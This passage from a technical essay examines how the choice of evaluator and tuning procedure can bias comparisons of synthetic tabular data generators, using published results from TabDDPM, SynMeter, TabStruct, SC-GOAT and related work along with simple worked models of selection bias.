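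The exception was a group of criteria that don't fit a final effect estimator. They compare candidates with a pseudo-outcome, a noisy stand-in for each patient's effect that combines the observed outcome with model predictions. In the main simulations, the linear versions of these criteria chose XGBoost candidates more often when they made errors. In the setting above, their choices had an error of only 1.04. The bias therefore depends on both which model a criterion uses and how it uses that model.

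TSTR differs from a plug-in criterion because it scores predictions against real labels, so a generator gains nothing from sharing the evaluator's errors. The generator can still gain by preserving exactly the relations that the evaluator can use, as generator B does with the deep tree. Curth and van der Schaar's results are a good reason to look for congeniality bias in TSTR scores, but we can't use them to estimate its size.

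### A warning about synthetic medical data

Amad, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data*, applied the idea to synthetic patient records. In their generator, STEAM, an ordinary generator produces the patients' characteristics, then a logistic regression assigns treatments, and finally an S-learner produces outcomes. Amad and colleagues warn that an S-learner trained on the resulting data may estimate treatment effects better than other learners would, but they don't measure whether it does.

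The worry is more pressing for their outcome score, which trains the same learner once on the real table and once on the synthetic one, then measures how far apart the two sets of estimated effects are. Suppose an S-learner fits the real outcomes badly and STEAM generates new outcomes from that bad fit. A second S-learner trained on the new outcomes will tend to recover the same bad fit, so the two sets of estimates will agree although both are wrong.

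Amad and colleagues average the score over four types of learner to reduce the bias. One is an S-learner, so a quarter of any advantage it gives remains in the average.

In one reassuring experiment, four different models generated outcomes for a simulated table with known treatment effects. Judged by the true effects, the S-learner's outcomes were the worst, scoring 1.279 against 0.525 for the T-learner's (lower is better). They also got the worst average score from the panel, 0.906 against 0.693, even though the panel included an S-learner. But the gap shrank from a factor of about 2.4 under the true effects to about 1.3 under the panel's average. Congeniality bias could cause that, and so could ordinary estimation error in the learners trained on real data. Separate scores for the four learners would help to tell these apart, but the paper gives only the average.

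The bias is also unlikely to explain STEAM's main results. On a birth-weight dataset, adding STEAM to TVAE cut the average error from 4.22 to 2.42. The S-learner's error would have had to fall by 7.2 to produce that 1.80 drop on its own.

### Logistic regressions as teachers

PATE-TabTransGAN has a more unusual link to one evaluator family, because its generator receives information about the real table during training only through logistic regressions. It is designed for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the output. Youssef and Woźniak divide the real table into separate parts and train a logistic regression on each to distinguish real rows from generated ones. These "teachers" vote on whether new generated rows look real, and the method adds noise to the vote. A neural network, the "student", learns from the noisy votes, and the generator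 learns to produce rows that the student classifies as real.

Youssef and Woźniak then ran TSTR with five classifiers on four datasets. Logistic regression had the highest AUC on two datasets and tied for the highest on the other two, which are small. It tied with three other classifiers at 0.74 on a breast cancer dataset with 286 rows, and with random forest at 0.59 on a cervical cancer dataset with 858 rows. A single decision tree was the weakest overall, with a mean AUC of 0.58.

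They measured that much. They also offer two explanations: the linear teachers pass mainly linear relations on to the generator, and trees overfit artefacts in the synthetic columns, such as rounding and smoothed tails. They call these explanations plausible in one place, state them as fact in another, and say in their conclusion only that the training process may have this effect. They didn't try other kinds of teacher or report how the five classifiers perform when trained on real rows, where logistic regression might also lead.

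A linear teacher needn't preserve the relations that a linear classifier later uses, which also complicates the explanation about teachers. The teachers distinguish real rows from generated ones and don't predict the label. In the worked example, a table in which z and y are unrelated has the same column averages as the real table. A logistic regression that takes z and y as two of its inputs can't distinguish these tables, because they differ in the product of the two columns. But a logistic regression that predicts y from z uses exactly that link between z and y.

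### A generator and an evaluator built from the same model

XGenBoost has the most direct overlap between generator and evaluator. It consists of two generators made from XGBoost models: a diffusion model for small tables, and a model for large tables that produces one column at a time. Achterberg and colleagues chose XGBoost because its built-in assumptions suit tables that mix numbers and categories. They also used XGBoost to measure the usefulness of the synthetic data, and as a detector for distinguishing synthetic rows from real ones.

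They compared 13 generators on 27 small datasets, counting four versions of their own diffusion model separately. Eight of the 13 use XGBoost, and these took six of the seven best average ranks for usefulness, with SMOTE in second place. The other two XGBoost-based generators came just behind TabDDPM, which uses a neural network, so a shared model doesn't guarantee a high rank.

On the large datasets, SMOTE had a better average rank for usefulness than XGenBoost (2.11 against 2.73), but SMOTE's figure appears to cover only the nine datasets, out of 11, on which it could run.

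XGBoost-based generators do well on small tables. This could be due to congeniality bias, or it could be because tree models make better generators for this kind of data, as Achterberg and colleagues think. Every usefulness score comes from XGBoost, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The detector could in principle miss flaws in XGenBoost's output that involve patterns XGBoost models can't represent. It still distinguished real rows from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.77 on hospital records of diabetes patients and 0.69 on census incomes, where 0.5 is chance.

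## Should a comparison use one strong evaluator or many?

Kotelnikov and colleagues recommend scoring generators with one strong predictor, tuned for each dataset, and think that the more common practice of averaging over weak models can mislead. Du and Li (2025), in *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms*, recommend a panel of eight tuned predictors. Kotelnikov and colleagues argue only against weak evaluators, so their argument is compatible with using several strong ones.

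### The case for one strong evaluator

They first argue that people with a real prediction task rarely settle for a weak model, so a weak model's score is a poor guide to the results they would get. The difference in strength is large. Trained on real rows, tuned CatBoost beat the weak-model average on all 16 datasets, by 0.040 to 0.247 in F1 or R2.

This is a good reason to distrust the level of a weak model's score, but a weaker reason to distrust its ranking of generators, since strictness alone doesn't change their order. Some people also have good reasons to use simple models. Many medical risk scores are logistic regressions, partly because doctors can read the weights. A comparison that used only boosted trees could miss the kind of harm to logistic regression that Ma and colleagues found.

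The second argument is that weak evaluators make synthetic data look more valuable than real data. Tuned CatBoost makes this less common but doesn't eliminate it. On a gesture recognition dataset, SMOTE's rows gave an F1 of 0.658 ± 0.007, against 0.636 ± 0.007 for real rows. One possible reason is that Kotelnikov and colleagues let tuning choose the size of the synthetic table, up to eight times that of the real one, and a strong evaluator can't correct for an unequal number of rows.

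### The case for a panel

Du and Li argue for using several predictors, partly because no single one is best on every table. That reason alone isn't enough, since a researcher could pick the strongest predictor for each table. Their stronger reason is that good synthetic data should reproduce how a whole range of models behave on the real data. Suppose an analyst has only the synthetic table and wants to choose between logistic regression and CatBoost. The synthetic table needs to rank the two models correctly, and a CatBoost score alone can't show whether it does.

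Their toolkit, SynMeter, uses eight evaluators: a support vector machine, logistic or ridge regression, a decision tree, a random forest, a multilayer perceptron, XGBoost, CatBoost and a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Du and Li tune each one on the real training rows. For each evaluator they then calculate

relative loss = (real-trained score − synthetic-trained score) / real-trained score,

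and average the eight losses to get what they call machine learning affinity. Despite the name, lower is better. If CatBoost scores 0.90 after training on real rows and 0.81 after training on synthetic ones, its relative loss is 0.09/0.90 = 0.10, or 10%.

Du and Li illustrate the need for a panel of evaluators with Magic, a physics dataset with 12,172 training rows. Of the six generators they compared on it, PrivSyn ranked third under linear regression (presumably logistic regression, since the target is a class) and fifth under decision trees. PrivSyn adjusts a synthetic table until its counts over small groups of columns match the real table's. This might preserve simple relations better than complicated ones, which would suit a linear model, but Du and Li didn't test this explanation.

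PrivSyn's affinity on Magic is 0.085, which also puts it fifth, just behind two generators with 0.073 and 0.075. The average gives it a definite rank, but someone who plans to use a linear model would still do better to look at the linear result. The choice is clearer at the top, where TabDDPM has the best affinity on 10 of the 12 datasets and GReaT on the other two. But Du and Li tuned the generators with an objective that included affinity, so these scores aren't an independent test.

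### Problems with the average

The relative loss has a sign, so a gain under one evaluator can cancel a loss under another. An invented example shows how badly this can go:

| | Real data | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.784 |
| CatBoost | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.882 |
| Affinity (signed) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Average absolute loss | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Generator A's losses are −0.10 and +0.10, so its affinity is 0, the best possible score. But an analyst who used A's table to choose a predictor would wrongly pick logistic regression. Generator B keeps the two predictors in the right order and loses only 2% under each, but its affinity is worse. Averaging the absolute losses ranks B first.

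Something similar happens with published scores. On MiniBooNE, TVAE's rows scored better than real rows under the weak models and worse under CatBoost. If the weak-model average counts as one evaluator and CatBoost as another, TVAE's average signed loss is about −0.006 and TabDDPM's is about −0.001, so TVAE wins. Averaging absolute losses instead gives TVAE 0.029 and TabDDPM 0.001, so TabDDPM wins.

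It isn't clear how much this affects Du and Li's own results. For numerical targets they use root mean square error (RMSE), which is higher when predictions are worse, so their printed formula would give a bad generator a negative affinity. But their published values for these datasets are all positive and sometimes above 1, so they must have reversed the sign or dropped it. If they dropped it for every dataset, nothing cancels.

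With RMSE, one failing predictor can again distort the result. On the dataset of news article popularity, PrivSyn's affinity is 1.992, meaning errors about three times as large as with real data, while the next worst generator has 0.498. Yet PrivSyn matched the distributions of the real columns and answered simple counting queries more accurately than any other generator there. A single evaluator with an error 17 times as large as with real data could have produced the 1.992, even if the other seven had lost nothing.

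Equal weights aren't neutral either, because four of the eight evaluators are built from decision trees, which gives trees half the weight. Suppose one generator loses 2% under each tree-based evaluator and 8% under each of the others, while a second loses 5.5% under all eight. The first has the lower average loss, 5% against 5.5%. But first averaging the four tree-based evaluators into one score and the two neural networks into another raises the first generator's average loss to 6.5%, so the second wins.

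Dividing by the real-trained score shifts the weights a little further. A drop of 0.05 is 10% for an evaluator that scores 0.50 on real data but only 5.6% for one that scores 0.90. Affinity therefore gives extra weight to losses under weaker evaluators, which Kotelnikov and colleagues would leave out.

None of this would matter much if papers printed the eight losses beside their average.

### Which column should the evaluator predict?

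A panel of predictors still predicts a single column, and *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2026) argues that the ranking of generators depends on which column is chosen. Its example is a simulated table about two balls, A and B. The columns include the balls' density, volumes and masses, the Earth's pull on ball A, and the gravitational force between the balls, which is the column to be predicted.

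Jiang and colleagues checked eight conditional independences that the physics implies. For example, once the mass of ball A is known, its density gives no more information about the Earth's pull on it. Seven of the eight held in TabDiff's rows. Only four held in SMOTE's rows, and those were the four that involve the target. But a TSTR score for the target put SMOTE ahead, at 0.94 to TabDiff's 0.83, where real data gets 1.

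They propose a score called global utility, which treats every column as the target in turn:

1. Choose one column as the target and use all the others as features.
2. Train an ensemble of predictors on the real training rows and score it on the real test rows.
3. Train the same kind of ensemble on the synthetic rows and score it on the same test rows.
4. Divide one score by the other so that 1 means "as good as real data". For a categorical column, this is the synthetic-trained balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) divided by the real-trained one. For a numerical column, it is the real-trained RMSE divided by the synthetic-trained one.
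5. Repeat for every column and average the ratios.

In the two-ball example, SMOTE's global utility is 0.24 and TabDiff's is 0.82, so the order reverses.

The ensemble in steps 2 and 3 combines nine predictors: five kinds of tree model, logistic regression, k-nearest neighbours, a multilayer perceptron and TabPFN. Unlike Du and Li's panel, the nine predictors together produce one score, so the ensemble is in effect a single strong evaluator. An ensemble also usually gives little weight to members that predict badly.

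Jiang and colleagues compared 13 generators on 29 datasets, 23 of them real and six simulated from causal models that experts had checked. On the simulated data, they could test whether the independences implied by the causal model held in each synthetic table. The share of independences that held had a rank correlation of 0.84 with global utility, but only 0.14 with the ordinary score for a single target. On five more simulated datasets, with 109 to 724 columns, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.13.

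Three diffusion models, TabDDPM, TabSYN and TabDiff, have the highest global utility on both the simulated and the real datasets. The table shows scores for six of the generators on the real datasets, rescaled between the worst and best performers on each dataset.

| Generator | Chosen target only | Global utility |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| TabDiff | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| TabSYN | 0.76 | 0.73 |
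| TVAE | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| CTGAN | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| TabDDPM | 0.27 | 0.72 |

TabDDPM ranks third of 13 on global utility but 11th on the chosen target. The 11th place is surprising because it did very well on chosen targets in both Kotelnikov and colleagues' and Du and Li's comparisons. The datasets differ, and Jiang and colleagues note that TabDDPM's official code can fail to converge on tables that mix numbers and categories. They also tuned each generator on its own training objective, whereas Kotelnikov and colleagues tuned with CatBoost's score. Nobody has tested which of these explains the lower rank.

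Jiang and colleagues also claim that global utility depends less on the choice of predictors than the single-target score does. When they replaced the nine tuned predictors with three untuned ones, all 13 generators kept the same rank on global utility, but CTGAN fell from second to 10th on the single-target score. Removing only k-nearest neighbours also noticeably changed the single-target ranking.

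This is good evidence that a score for one column is fragile, but weaker evidence that global utility is free of evaluator-specific bias, because every set of predictors tested included both XGBoost and TabPFN. If those two largely determine each ensemble's score, the rankings would agree even if both models were biased toward the same generators. A set made only of linear models or only of neural networks would have been a harder test.

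Global utility has some of the same weaknesses as affinity. A ratio above 1 on one column can offset a poor ratio on another. Equal weights also count columns that nobody will want to predict, and a column of pure noise adds a ratio near 1 for almost any generator, which dilutes the differences between generators. Jiang and colleagues call the link with causal structure an empirical finding, not a proof, and they can't check it on the real datasets, whose true structure is unknown.

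When Jiang and colleagues averaged raw scores instead of ratios, the correlation with the independence tests fell from 0.84 to 0.57. This result does support Du and Li's decision to divide by the real-trained score.

### How long does the strongest model stay strongest?

Using only the strongest predictor also requires knowing which one that is. CatBoost has already lost its lead on some benchmarks to tabular foundation models such as TabPFN.

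The new ranking isn't settled either. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) compared four tabular foundation models with six other predictors, including CatBoost, on tables sampled from 316 physics equations. The foundation models led with default settings and still led after the other models were tuned. Tenachi and colleagues report that tuning reversed the order on another benchmark, BeyondArena. That benchmark excludes tables generated by exact formulas, so the difference in data may explain the conflicting results.

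Tenachi and colleagues tested predictions outside the range of the training data, using 2,000 training rows. TabPFN-3 performed best, followed by a Gaussian process, a method that fits smooth functions and estimates their uncertainty. Neither Du and Li nor Jiang and colleagues include a Gaussian process among their evaluators. The strongest model evidently depends on the kind of table and the amount of tuning as well as the year.

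Changing the evaluator makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. A generator scored with CatBoost in 2022 and another scored with TabPFN-3 in 2026 can't be ranked from their published numbers, so both need rescoring with the same predictor. Keeping CatBoost as a fixed reference would avoid this, but its scores would gradually become a poorer measure of what the best available predictor could do with the data.

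Pretraining may also expose an evaluator to the benchmark's real data, a problem CatBoost doesn't have. TabDPT, one of the four that Tenachi and colleagues tested, learned from 122 real datasets. If a benchmark's real table is among them, TabDPT might predict its test rows fairly well even from poor synthetic data, which would shrink the gaps between generators. Tenachi and colleagues found no sign that models did better on tables they had seen, but their test couldn't have detected an advantage smaller than about one rank position. A comparison that used TabPFN as the only evaluator would also be hard to interpret if it included TabPFGen, which generates its rows with TabPFN.

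### Matching the evaluator to the use

If the people releasing a synthetic table know which model its recipients will train and which column they will predict, that model is the right evaluator. Adding other models would only make the result less relevant to those recipients. The evaluation should also follow the same procedure the recipients will use. Du and Li tune their evaluators on real rows, but recipients who have only the synthetic table must tune on synthetic rows and could end up with worse settings.

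If the column is known but the model isn't, it is better to use several strong predictors from different families and report each one's score separately, beside its real-data score. Logistic regression belongs among them even when it is clearly weaker, because some recipients will use it. If recipients will use the table to choose between models, the most direct measure is Kendall's tau between the predictors' rankings after training on real rows and after training on synthetic rows. Neither a CatBoost score nor affinity measures how well these rankings agree.

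A hospital that publishes a synthetic table for general research doesn't know which model researchers will use or which column they will predict, so it has to vary both when comparing generators. With 20 columns and four evaluators, each generator gets 80 scores, which the hospital has to average in some way. It should also look at the lowest scores, since a generator with a slightly better average may have lost a relation that a later study depends on.

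## How can tuning with one model family favour that family?

Developers often use an evaluator to choose each generator's hyperparameters, so the choice of evaluator can affect a comparison before anyone scores the finished generators. If they keep the settings with the highest CatBoost score, those settings won partly because they produce better data, partly because the data suits CatBoost and partly by luck. Scoring on fresh test rows removes the effect of luck, but the scores still favour data that suits CatBoost. That advantage could in principle reverse a ranking, but there is little evidence that it does in practice. Kotelnikov and colleagues, who tuned with CatBoost, looked for the effect in TabDDPM and didn't find it.

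### The tuning loop

Kotelnikov and colleagues ran the same kind of search for every generator on every dataset:

1. Optuna, a library for automated searches, proposes a combination of hyperparameters. TabDDPM has seven: the learning rate, the batch size, the number of denoising steps, the number of training iterations, the depth and width of its network, and the size of the synthetic table.
2. The generator trains on the real training rows with those settings.
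3. The trained generator produces five synthetic tables from different random seeds.
4. CatBoost trains on each table and predicts the labels of the real validation rows.
5. The average of the five F1 or R2 scores becomes the score of the trial.
6. After the last trial, the settings with the highest score win.

TabDDPM, TVAE and SMOTE each got 50 tuning trials per dataset, while CTABGAN and CTABGAN+ each got 35. Tuning TabDDPM on one dataset therefore meant training 50 generators and 250 CatBoost models, five per generator.

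Tuning selects the trial with the best CatBoost score. The choice doesn't depend on TabDDPM's training loss or on any relation between columns that CatBoost doesn't need to predict the label.

Some of these settings could plausibly matter more to one family than to another. One example is the size of the synthetic table. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues, 2023) measured its effect on two classifiers of film reviews. One was BERT, a language model with extensive pretraining, and the other was a small convolutional network (CNN) trained only on the synthetic reviews. When the number of synthetic reviews rose sixfold, BERT's accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.7% and the CNN's from 83.2% to 85.8%. If size were the only setting, tuning with either classifier would therefore select the larger set. But if getting more reviews meant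 a worse value for another setting, tuning with the CNN could still select the larger set when tuning with BERT would not.

### What happens when the best of many trials wins

A small model makes the effect precise. Write the validation score of one trial as

S = Q + B + N,

where Q is quality that raises every evaluator's score, B is the match with the tuning evaluator's family, and N is noise. Suppose that the three are independent, that each follows a normal distribution with mean zero, and that every trial is a fresh draw. All the gains below are then relative to an average setting.

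Let m_K be the average of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.16 for 5 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100. The winning score then averages m_K × sd(S), where sd(S) is the standard deviation of the scores:

sd(S) = √(var(Q) + var(B) + var(N)).

For independent normal variables, each component's expected share of a given score equals its share of the variance, so

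E[Q | S] = S × var(Q) / var(S).

Putting the two together gives the expected quality of the winner:

E[Q of the winner] = m_K × var(Q) / sd(S).

The same formula holds for B and N, with var(B) or var(N) in place of var(Q).

Suppose that Q and B each have a standard deviation of 1 and that N has one of 0.5. Then sd(S) is √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5. With 50 trials, the winner gains on average 1.5 in quality (2.25 × 1/1.5), another 1.5 in match, and about 0.4 in noise (2.25 × 0.25/1.5), for a validation score of about 3.4.

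If the developers score the winner with CatBoost again, on new synthetic tables and real test rows, the noise averages out and the score falls to 3.0, half of which is still due to match. An evaluator from an unrelated family would give 1.5. XGBoost would probably give a score in between, because it belongs to CatBoost's family and may share much of the match. For instance, if its match had a correlation of 0.6 with CatBoost's, it would give 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.4. That makes XGBoost a rather weak held-out evaluator for a generator tuned with CatBoost.

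More careful tuning doesn't solve this. Without noise, the winner would gain about 1.6 in both quality and match, slightly more than with noise. With 100 trials instead of 50, it would gain about 1.7 in each.

Selecting for this match also reduces the gain in quality. If B didn't vary between settings, the same 50 trials would raise quality by 2.0 instead of 1.5. Someone who plans to use logistic regression therefore loses 0.5 because the search partly selected for settings that suit CatBoost. Those settings may also make the data worse for other models. If the correlation between Q and B is −0.5, the gain in quality drops to 1.0.

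The model is crude. Optuna uses earlier results to choose its next settings, so its draws aren't independent. Real scores also have a ceiling, so the best trials bunch together. Nobody has measured the spread of B for any of these generators, and the problem disappears if that spread is close to zero.

If a paper reports test scores from the tuning evaluator for both the default and the tuned settings, the difference between them is the gain in general quality (Q) plus the gain in match (B). Unless tuning made general quality worse, the gain in match can't be larger than this difference.

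### Equal tuning can still be unequal

If tuning raised every generator's match by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change. It has no reason to do so.

Running 35 trials instead of 50 makes little difference. With 35 trials, m_K is about 2.11, so a generator with the spreads above would gain 1.4 in match instead of 1.5. Leaving a rival at its default settings biases the comparison much more. If the rival's defaults are no better than an average setting and the two generators are otherwise alike, the tuned one leads by 3.0 under CatBoost and by 1.5 under an unrelated evaluator.

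Flexibility can matter even when the number of trials is the same. Take two generators that are equally good on average, with the same spread of quality and the same noise. The first has settings that change its match with CatBoost a lot (a standard deviation of 1). The second has settings that barely affect it (0.25). After 50 trials each:

| | Flexible match | Rigid match |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | 1.50 | 1.96 |
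| Gain in match | 1.50 | 0.12 |
| Test score from CatBoost | 3.00 | 2.09 |
| Test score from an unrelated family | 1.50 | 1.96 |

The flexible generator wins by 0.91 under CatBoost and loses by 0.46 under the unrelated evaluator. Nobody broke any rule, since both generators were tuned with the same evaluator, validation rows and number of trials.

It is hard to say which real generators are flexible in this sense. In Kotelnikov and colleagues' search, TabDDPM has seven settings and SMOTE only three, but TVAE and the two CTABGAN models also have seven. The number of settings doesn't measure how much they change the data's match with CatBoost rather than its general quality.

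### A check with a neural network

Kotelnikov and colleagues tested for the effect by tuning TabDDPM again with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) as the evaluator, then scoring both tuned models with an MLP. The results cover 12 of the 16 datasets and appear in both the 2022 and conference versions of the paper. The scores below are R2 for Abalone, California Housing, House, Insurance and King, and F1 for the rest.

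| Dataset | TabDDPM tuned with CatBoost | TabDDPM tuned with perceptron | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.569 | 0.559 | 0.581 |
| Adult | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.795 |
| Buddy | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.905 |
| California Housing | 0.809 | 0.803 | 0.808 |
| Cardio | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.739 |
| Churn | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.741 |
| Default | 0.679 | 0.674 | 0.688 |
| Diabetes | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.754 |
| House | 0.643 | 0.626 | 0.614 |
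| Insurance | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| King | 0.804 | 0.799 | 0.882 |
| Wilt | 0.921 | 0.914 | 0.905 |

If tuning fits a generative model to the evaluator used in the search, the version tuned with the perceptron should do better here. It does worse on ten datasets, ties on Cardio and does better only on Insurance. Kotelnikov and colleagues conclude that CatBoost guidance "does not introduce any sort of" bias towards CatBoost.

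The average difference is about 0.005, and no single difference in the table is larger than the sum of its two ± figures. But ten of the eleven differences are in the same direction, which would be unusual if the two versions were equally good, so CatBoost may have been the better guide for tuning, even for a perceptron.

This result is slightly odd, and the most likely explanations limit what the check can prove. One is that tuning with a noisy evaluator selects worse settings, even when that same evaluator is used to score them. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for quality, 0.5 for match with each family, and, for noise, 0.25 with CatBoost and 1.5 with the perceptron. After 50 trials with each, the version tuned with CatBoost would score 1.96 under the perceptron, and the version tuned with the perceptron would score 1.50. The CatBoost version would win even though tuning had also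 raised its match with CatBoost by 0.49.

To separate the two effects, they would also need to score the perceptron-tuned version with CatBoost, and they don't report that score. The noise explanation has little support, though, because the perceptron doesn't look much noisier than CatBoost. On these 12 datasets, the ± figures for the CatBoost-tuned version average about 0.008 under the perceptron and 0.007 under CatBoost. The perceptron's searches may also have been unlucky.

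A comparison with real data gives some further reassurance. On the 15 datasets for which the paper reports results under both evaluators, the CatBoost-tuned version falls short of real data by an average of 0.011 under CatBoost and 0.004 under the perceptron. If tuning had strongly matched the version to CatBoost, the shortfall should have been smaller under CatBoost. However, the averages depend heavily on a few datasets, and the shortfall is smaller under the perceptron on seven datasets and larger on seven.

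The four missing datasets are Facebook, Gesture, Higgs and MiniBooNE. They include the three largest, so computing time may be the reason, although the paper says only that the results cover a subset. MiniBooNE's omission is unfortunate because the results from CatBoost and the weak models differed most on that dataset. Its CatBoost-tuned version scored 0.938 with the perceptron, against 0.936 for real data, so those settings evidently worked for a neural network too. It is unknown whether settings chosen using the perceptron would have worked better.

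The larger gap is that Kotelnikov and colleagues report perceptron scores only for TabDDPM and real data. Their check tests whether settings chosen with CatBoost also work for another model family. It doesn't test whether the comparison with TVAE, CTABGAN+ and SMOTE was fair, because those generators' perceptron scores are unknown. SMOTE could have the highest perceptron score on some datasets. It's equally possible that tuning matched the other generators to CatBoost but didn't do the same for TabDDPM, in which case the published CatBoost scores understate TabDDPM's lead.

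A perceptron wouldn't be an entirely neutral evaluator for that comparison either. TabDDPM itself uses a perceptron to remove noise, and Kotelnikov and colleagues took the design of both networks from the same earlier paper. This similarity might affect a comparison with SMOTE, which contains no network, but it doesn't affect the comparison between two versions of TabDDPM, since both contain the same kind of network.

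The best available evidence on the rivals is the weak-model average, which is available for every generator after tuning with CatBoost. TabDDPM leads on eight of the 16 datasets by this measure, about as often as when CatBoost is the evaluator. A match with CatBoost is therefore unlikely to explain most of its success, though the weak models include trees, which could benefit from some of the same match.

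### Tuning on several measures at once

In SynMeter, Du and Li tune with a broader objective. For each trial they add up three numbers and look for the lowest total:

objective = fidelity + machine learning affinity + query error.

The fidelity term is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Du and Li average it over single columns and pairs of columns. Affinity is the average relative loss across their eight predictors. To measure query error, they compare the real and synthetic tables' answers to 1,000 random questions, such as what share of people are between 30 and 40, married and employed. Most generators get 50 trials, and GReaT gets 20.

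A panel should dilute the match with any one family. If we consider affinity alone, we can give each family an independent match with a standard deviation of 1. The four tree-based predictors share one match, the two neural networks share another, and the support vector machine and logistic regression have one each. With the same noise as before, 50 trials raise quality by about 1.8, compared with 1.5 when tuning with CatBoost alone. The match with trees rises by 0.9, because trees make up half the panel. The match with neural networks rises by 0.4 and the others by 0.2 each. The panel is therefore better than one predictor, but it still favours the family with the most members.

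Fidelity and query error involve no predictor and should dilute the match further, by an amount that depends on their scale relative to affinity. Du and Li give all three terms a weight of 1 and say that the terms' values fall within the same range. That holds for TabDDPM on Adult, where the final values are 0.020 for fidelity, 0.014 for affinity and 0.006 for query error. For CTGAN on an insurance dataset they are 0.090, 1.700 and 0.055, so affinity makes up 92% of the total. Affinity probably dominates the search in that case because it is nearly 20 times larger than the next term, but a search responds to how much each term varies between trials, which the paper doesn't report.

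Du and Li report that tuning improved every generator on every term. The table shows the average percentage improvement over default settings for five of the eight generators, with fidelity measured against the test rows.

| Generator | Fidelity | Affinity | Query error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 13.65 | 13.67 | 11.95 |
| PrivSyn | 2.92 | 12.08 | 1.12 |
| TVAE | 0.67 | 5.29 | 2.67 |
| CTGAN | 9.60 | 0.57 | 8.63 |
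| GReaT | 9.21 | 1.14 | 1.77 |

The search was designed to improve these same quantities. The gains show that it worked, but not that the tables would also score better under a ninth predictor or another measure of quality.

The gains are also very uneven. TabDDPM and CTGAN had 50 trials each, but tuning improved TabDDPM's affinity by almost 14% and CTGAN's by less than 1%. The flexible and rigid generators illustrate the same kind of inequality, although TabDDPM's extra gain may be mostly or entirely a real improvement in quality.

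The gain from tuning is too small to explain TabDDPM's lead in any case. If the percentages are reductions in the loss, undoing the tuning would raise TabDDPM's affinity by about 16% on average. The closest of its ten wins is on a dataset of online shoppers, where its affinity is 0.006 and GReaT's is 0.009. Without tuning, TabDDPM's affinity there would be roughly 0.007, and it would still win. The 14% reduction is an average over datasets, so a single dataset could behave differently, but most of the other margins are far wider.

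### When the same classifier tunes and reports

*A supervised generative optimization approach for tabular data* (Nakamura-Sakai, Hamad and colleagues, 2023) uses the same classifier, XGBoost, to tune and evaluate its method, SC-GOAT. The method first tunes individual generators to get the highest validation AUC from XGBoost. It then mixes rows from four generators, searching for the proportions that maximise the same score. The final results are XGBoost's AUC on test rows.

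The four generators are CTGAN, TVAE, a Gaussian copula (which models each column separately and then adds the correlations between them) and CopulaGAN (which combines a copula with a GAN). The table shows the results for Adult in per cent, averaged over ten repeats. XGBoost trained on real rows scores 90.51.

| Generator | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | 76.43 | 76.43 |
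| CopulaGAN | 80.18 | 79.58 |
| TVAE | 82.59 | 82.92 |
| CTGAN | 83.12 | 84.28 |
| CTABGAN+ | 83.25 | not tuned |
| SC-GOAT mixture | 87.87 | 88.12 |

Tuning the individual generators did very little. CTGAN improved the most, by 1.2 points, so its match with XGBoost probably improved by no more than that. CopulaGAN got slightly worse. Nakamura-Sakai and colleagues suggest that their search may have been too narrow or that these generators aren't sensitive to their settings. The Gaussian copula had no settings to tune.

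The search for proportions had a much larger effect. Even with default generators, the mixture beat the best single generator, CTABGAN+, by 4.6 points. CTABGAN+ wasn't tuned at all because tuning it would have taken too long. The mixture's score in the "default" column already includes a search guided by XGBoost, so the column compares a tuned mixture with untuned single generators.

The lead may still be mostly real. Different generators make different mistakes, and a mixture could dilute each one's mistakes with better rows from the others. In one run on Adult, the search took about a fifth of its rows from the Gaussian copula, the weakest of the four generators. But mixtures might also suit boosted trees in particular, because trees can split off a region where one generator's rows are misleading, while a logistic regression has to fit a single boundary to all the rows. Test scores from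 logistic regression or a perceptron would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper has none.

The mixture's advantage on Adult is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.1% against every rival, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It could still come from a match between the mixture and XGBoost, which did the scoring in all ten repeats.

A search also can't create an advantage when the generators have nothing useful to combine. On a balanced version of the credit-card fraud data, the search took every row from TVAE, so it got exactly TVAE's score. On the original, highly imbalanced version, the mixture of default generators scored 94.60, below the untuned CTABGAN+ at 96.70.

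None of this is a problem for a bank that intends to train XGBoost, since SC-GOAT is explicitly designed to improve one chosen prediction task. The results are much weaker evidence that its mixtures are better synthetic data for other purposes.

Han and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they used XGBoost to help choose training checkpoints for DiffICL's six rivals but also reported scores from other predictors, including a perceptron. If this choice had suited the rivals to XGBoost, they should have trailed DiffICL by less under XGBoost than under the perceptron. Only TabSYN did, trailing by 2.6 points under XGBoost and 5.7 under the perceptron. TVAE trailed by 5.4 under both, and the other four trailed by less under the perceptron. This is some evidence against a large effect. But checkpoints from a single training run probably differ less than complete sets of hyperparameters,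 so choosing among them had less potential to favour XGBoost.

### Tuning without a classifier

Developers can also leave predictors out of the tuning loop. Kurakin and colleagues considered this for synthetic text, mainly to save computation. They fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on reviews and news articles, under differential privacy, to generate synthetic ones. Judging each candidate setting by its usefulness would mean generating a full dataset, then training and possibly tuning a classifier on it. So they looked for measures that needed less computation and put the candidates in nearly the same order.

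The simplest measure is perplexity, which shows how poorly the language model predicts real text it hasn't seen. Its rank correlation with the downstream classifier's accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.74 for comparing the frequencies of single words and 0.83 for pairs of words. Kurakin and colleagues recommend perplexity where it is available, since developers can calculate it while the model is still training.

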